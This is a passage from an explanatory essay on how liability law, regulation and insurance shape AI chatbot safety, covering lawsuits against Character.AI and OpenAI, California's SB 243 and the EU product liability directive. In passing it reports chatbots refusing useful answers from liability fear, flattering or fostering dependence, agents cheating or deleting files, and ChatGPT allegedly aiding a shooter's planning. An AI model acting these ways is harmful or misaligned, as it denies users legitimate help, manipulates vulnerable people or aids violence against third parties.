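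Safety features that big buyers demand sometimes end up protecting other customers too. In the mid-1980s, the US government ordered 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, at a time when hardly any American cars had them. The order gave Ford a reason to build airbags and helped show that they worked in ordinary driving.

Some improvements to AI models also carry over from business customers to ordinary users. If businesses insist on agents that don't cheat, delete files or leak data, the AI company will probably fix the underlying model, which consumers often use too. But companies add much of a consumer chatbot's personality, memory, notifications and age checks separately. An employer has little reason to ask how a chatbot behaves when a user tries to say goodbye, or what it tells a teenager who thinks nobody else understands them. Dedicated companion apps have few business customers.

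Schools have more reason to ask about safety, because they buy for the children who might be harmed. A school can insist on strict settings for the accounts it pays for, but at home the children can open the ordinary version, or a companion app that no school would buy.

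## What do lawsuits and regulation add to the fear of losing customers?

A family that can't judge a chatbot in advance can still sue the company if something goes wrong. The risk of paying damages should make a company more careful, as the risk of losing customers does. Legal scholars disagree about how much safety lawsuits add to what customers and regulators already achieve.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

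For every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident in the United States, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs. Polinsky and Shavell argue that lawsuits over widely sold products are often not worth their cost, because journalists and regulators already watch those products closely. A lawsuit makes a product safer only if it leads to a precaution the company would not otherwise have taken. Their example is a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Buyers may not see why they need the shield and regulators may overlook it, but a manufacturer that fears being sued may add it.

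Lawsuits over products increased greatly in the 1970s and 1980s, but in a review of research on small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, none of the studies found a measurable fall in accidents as a result. Small-aircraft makers were spending roughly nine times as much on liability by the 1980s, and researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase.

All three industries have strict regulators, and Polinsky and Shavell count regulation as one of the two forces that can make lawsuits unnecessary, so their argument doesn't support relying on customers alone. They expect lawsuits to be more useful where customers and regulators both put little pressure on companies. The FDA has to approve a vaccine before people can use it, but no American agency has to approve a companion chatbot, so their doubts about liability apply much less to these chatbots than to cars.

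Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, objected that customers often react too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them. Lawsuits also strengthen regulation and the fear of losing customers, because they can uncover how a product came to be dangerous, make news and prompt regulators to act. They added that if lawsuits and regulation do the same job, that is as good a reason to abolish regulation as to abolish lawsuits. They also cited George Eads and Peter Reuter's interviews with company executives, which suggested that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though companies often couldn't tell what the courts required of them.

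In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell replied that Goldberg and Zipursky had misrepresented them, because they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They said their critics had cited no study in which liability reduced accidents and had ignored the legal costs of a system they compared to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn. They also complained that their critics had quoted selectively from John Graham's study of car safety. Graham thought liability had contributed to several improvements but had not been necessary for any of them, and he could detect no effect on the death rate.

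Suppose a product kills 100 users a year, and its maker must pay $14.2 million for each death, with legal costs of the same amount. Liability would have to prevent 50 deaths to justify its legal costs through safety alone, because the benefit would then be $710 million, equal to the legal costs over the other 50 deaths. If only one death in ten leads to a payment, legal costs are much lower and preventing about nine deaths is enough. Studies of national accident rates could easily miss a 9% reduction, so the lack of a measurable effect doesn't settle the debate.

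### How damages strengthen the threat of losing customers

Juan José Ganuza, Fernando Gomez and Marta Robles (2016) showed in *Product Liability versus Reputation* that liability can make reputation work better. In their model, unlike Klein and Leffler's, even careful sellers sometimes have accidents. Buyers can see an accident but not whether the seller was careful, so they have to punish every seller that has one.

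In the example, care costs the seller 3.5 per period and reduces the chance of an accident from 1 to 0.2. The price is 5.5. After an accident, buyers stay away for *T* periods and then return. Money that arrives one period later is worth 0.8 times as much.

Care costs the seller 3.5 and reduces the chance of an accident by 0.8, so it pays only if each accident costs the seller at least 3.5/0.8 = 4.375. Without liability, all of that loss must come from customers leaving.

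Let *V* be the value of a careful business that is open to customers, and let *x* = 0.8^(*T*+1), the present value of 1 received when buyers return. The business earns 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 now. It has a 0.8 chance of being open next period and a 0.2 chance of having to wait out a boycott, so

*V* = 2 + 0.8 × 0.8*V* + 0.2*xV*, which gives *V* = 2/(0.36 − 0.2*x*).

If buyers stay away for *T* periods after an accident, the accident costs the seller (0.8 − *x*)*V*, where *x* = 0.8^(*T* + 1). This loss reaches 4.375 only if *x* is at most 0.0222. Since 0.8^17 is 0.0225 and 0.8^18 is 0.0180, *T* + 1 must be at least 18, so buyers must stay away for at least 17 periods.

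If the seller also owes 1 in liability per accident and the price stays the same, a careful seller pays 0.2 per period on average, so it earns 1.8 instead of 2. Losing customers then has to cost it only 3.375 per accident, and *x* can be as high as 0.2. Since 0.8^7 is 0.210 and 0.8^8 is 0.168, **seven periods are enough**.

A small payment shortens the boycott so much because the seller cares little about sales in the distant future. Even if buyers never came back, an accident would cost the seller only 4.44, barely more than the 4.375 required. The table shows the same calculation for two other rules.

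| Liability per accident | Boycott needed | Share of periods in which a careful seller can sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 periods | 23% |
| 1 | 7 periods | 42% |
| 1, but only if the seller was careless | 4 periods | 56% |
| 4.375 | None | 100% |

The third rule, negligence, makes the seller pay only for accidents caused by its carelessness. This works better than making it pay for every accident, because a careful seller owes no damages and so has more profit to lose if customers leave. But courts have to be able to tell who was careful, and Ganuza and colleagues found that court errors weaken the effect.

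Liability matters even more when people can't trace every accident. In this example, if buyers fail to trace one accident in ten, even a permanent boycott won't make the seller take care. With liability of 1 for each accident that buyers and courts trace, a nine-period boycott is enough to make the seller take care.

Real customers may not stay away for even seven periods. Customers in the model know that the seller was probably careful and that its next product will be as safe as the last, so each has little reason to boycott it. Users who have grown dependent on a chatbot, or who believe its delusions, may not leave at all. If they stay, damages have to supply the whole 4.375 for harms to them.

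### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply product liability to words and ideas. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. She was also not ready to rule that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

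Conway decided only whether the case could continue, and the settlement in January 2026 ended it before a jury or an appeal court could consider the question. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI is still arguing in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, let alone a defective one.

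A chatbot's design is hard to separate from the ideas it expresses. Notifications and age checks are clearly design. But training also shapes what a chatbot tells someone who feels persecuted, and a company that rewards flattery in training is making a design choice, even though users see it only in the chatbot's replies.

AI companies may also have less legal protection than social networks. Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that courts had rejected this defence for chatbots. That makes sense, because the company's own model writes the replies.

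Victims can sometimes win without a product liability claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline negligent. State governments can also sue under consumer protection laws. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 use the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Sharing the work makes each case much cheaper.

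### New laws in California and Europe

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

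Users injured because a company broke these rules can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees. The $1,000 is close to the $1,200 a company loses when a $20 subscriber leaves, but users can claim it without leaving, even for harms otherwise too small to take to court. Another California law, also in force since January, stops companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

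SB 243 requires companies to reduce engagement slightly, which customers rarely demand. But a dependent user can easily ignore a suggestion to take a break, and a teenager can lie about their age. Other states are considering chatbot laws, and *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their main products.

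The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The old rules still cover products that companies put on the market before that date, though a substantially changed chatbot can count as a new product. People in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for its parliament to act before they can use the new rules.

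Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that it harmed them. But a court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons and the victim's claim is likely to be true.

The directive doesn't cover every kind of bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court heard a case about an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a skin reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, too, information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that gives similarly harmful advice is defective software or a source of bad information.

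The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), though it will make companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people even if they were not at fault. *Agents IA* reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Repeat-customer incentives are fairly strong here, because customers notice missing money quickly and know who was handling it.

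The EU also dropped the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier to sue companies at fault for harm caused by their AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and renewed calls for such a law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over bringing liability rules back. A Green member who wanted them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

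### Proposals in Washington

Congress has several competing proposals. In June 2026, senators from both parties introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules for chatbots on child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

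Two other drafts would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft, which a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these four proposals was law when the reports appeared.

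A federal override of state law could leave users with less protection even if the federal rules look stricter. Users can sue to enforce California's law themselves. If only a federal agency could enforce the new duty of care, users' protection would depend on that agency's budget and on who was running it.

### Companies that can't pay

A judgment-proof company can't pay the damages a court might order, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it. Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. Suppose a small app company owns $2 million and has a 10% chance each year of causing one death, with damages of $14.2 million. A precaution would reduce the chance to 2%. That would prevent an expected $1.136 million of harm a year, but the company can lose only $2 million, so it won't spend more than $160,000 a year (8% of $2 million) on the precaution.

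Losing customers doesn't fill this gap, because most of a small software company's value is its future business. If a death has already driven the customers away, a court can take little. Owners can also pay themselves the profits each year, or sell the product and leave the legal claims with the old company, as the parties to Character.AI's sale tried to do in their contract.

One remedy is to let victims sue a richer company that supplied the technology. Conway allowed Garcia's claims against Google to proceed on the theory that Google had helped build Character.AI's product. The risk of such lawsuits gives large AI providers a reason to check who uses their models, but they may respond by refusing to serve small companies.

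Compulsory insurance is another remedy. If the small app company had to insure against the full $14.2 million, taking the precaution would cut a fair premium from $1.42 million to $284,000. The company would then be willing to spend up to $1.136 million on the precaution, which is what it is worth. This works only if the insurer can check that the company took the precaution. If every app company pays the same premium, insurance makes them less careful.

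Insurers have sometimes been good at preventing harm. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. The company could learn why boilers exploded because they were much alike and exploded often enough. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue that insurers usually do far less to prevent harm than their admirers suppose, because better safety advice also helps competitors who later insure the same clients.

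Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses that remove cover for harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. A small company may not notice the clause until someone sues. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, enough to pay for about 21 deaths at $14.2 million each. One of the newspaper's sources said the cover was much smaller.

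### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

American courts usually require victims to show that the product more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose 10 in 100,000 people with a certain illness would kill themselves anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 15. The chatbot caused a third of the deaths, but no family can show from these figures alone that it probably caused their relative's death, so the company pays nothing. If the rate rose to 25, the chatbot would probably have caused any given death, and the company could have to pay for all 25 even though it caused only 15.

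Chat logs make some lawsuits much easier to prove because they record what the chatbot said and when. A family poisoned by cough syrup may have only an empty bottle as evidence. But a log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and the company usually holds the logs. They are also least useful for slow harms such as dependence, which no single reply causes.

### Refusals, small companies and delay

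Liability can make a chatbot too cautious, because a company pays damages for harmful answers but not for refusing to give useful ones. Suppose a medical answer is worth $1 to the average user and has a one in 100 million chance of causing a death, for which the company would pay $14 million. The expected damages are 14 cents, less than the answer is worth to the user, so the company should give it. But if a free user brings in $1 a year over 1,000 conversations, the company earns only a tenth of a cent from each. A company that considered only its own money would refuse to answer, and the user might turn to a worse source.

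Evidence from medicine suggests that the threat of lawsuits can also lead to precautions that add expense without making people much safer. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan (1996) studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial increase in deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering some tests and treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

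Customers can partly correct this mistake. They notice refusals at once and complain about them, as Character.AI's users did about its filters, so the fear of losing them pushes a company to refuse less often. The two incentives can balance each other, though probably not exactly. A paying customer who needs medical information has more influence than a free user with the same need.

Rules also cost small companies more per user. If age checks, legal advice and annual reports cost $500,000, that is $100 per user for an app with 5,000 subscribers and half a cent per user for a service with 100 million. An exemption for small companies would help them compete, but it would remove legal protection where customers have the least power and where, by Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits are most useful. A cheaper standard set of precautions, perhaps built into the model that a small company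 rents, would be better than an exemption.

The law is also slow. Judge Conway's ruling came 15 months after Sewell Setzer died, and the settlement came nearly two years after his death. The European Commission proposed the new product liability directive in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules start to apply more than four years after the proposal. Companies can replace a model several times a year. Courts can apply broad duties, such as taking reasonable care, to products nobody had imagined when the law passed, but companies have to guess what those duties require.

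### Harm to people who aren't customers

Customers punish a company for hurting them, but have much less reason to punish it for hurting strangers. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which loses business if its pizzas make customers ill but not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion the next quarter. Polinsky and Shavell therefore consider liability to strangers easier to justify than liability to customers, even though the legal costs are similar.

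A customer may use an AI product to harm someone else. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on litigation over the Florida State University shooting, in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband and that free speech rights don't shield OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone.

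OpenAI reasonably argues that facts about guns are available in any library, and a company that had to pay for every crime committed with its information would refuse many innocent questions. These arguments are weaker if a chatbot keeps helping someone who has made a violent plan clear. In both cases, the company is unlikely to lose many customers, because people who want help with a crime won't leave when they get it, and ordinary customers rarely hear what the chatbot told them.

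Suing is also harder for people who aren't customers. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed it and ChatGPT carried warnings about mistakes, though Walters had never agreed to those warnings. The EU's product liability directive lets anyone injured by a defective product seek compensation, whether or not they bought it, but it doesn't cover a false accusation when the only harm is a lost job or a damaged reputation.

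Some AI systems can cause harm before they have any customers. Jahangir notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for damage caused during testing. At that stage nobody can cancel a subscription to the product, though customers might abandon the company's other products.

### Losses larger than the company

Even the richest company can't pay full damages if the harm is large enough. At $14.2 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for about 70,000 deaths. Any deaths beyond that cost its shareholders nothing, because limited liability means they can't lose more than their shares are worth.

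Suppose such a company runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected harm is $14.2 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion, even if every customer leaves and courts seize everything it owns. Removing the risk for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders more than they could expect to save. The managers might still pay for the precaution because they and their families could be among the dead, but that motive doesn't depend on repeat business.

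Insurance helps only up to a limit. US law requires nuclear plants to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to roughly that amount. Gabriel Weil (2024) suggests making AI companies pay extra damages when they cause smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that they pay for part of the larger risk while they still have the money. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate how close it came to a catastrophe.

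Regulators can act before anyone is hurt. Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation has an advantage over lawsuits when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape being sued, and that lawsuits have an advantage when companies know much more about the risks than regulators do. Both conditions apply to catastrophic AI risk. A power to block unsafe models, like the one in the Senate draft, would not depend on a company's ability to pay, but officials would have to recognise an unsafe model before its release, using evidence largely from the company.
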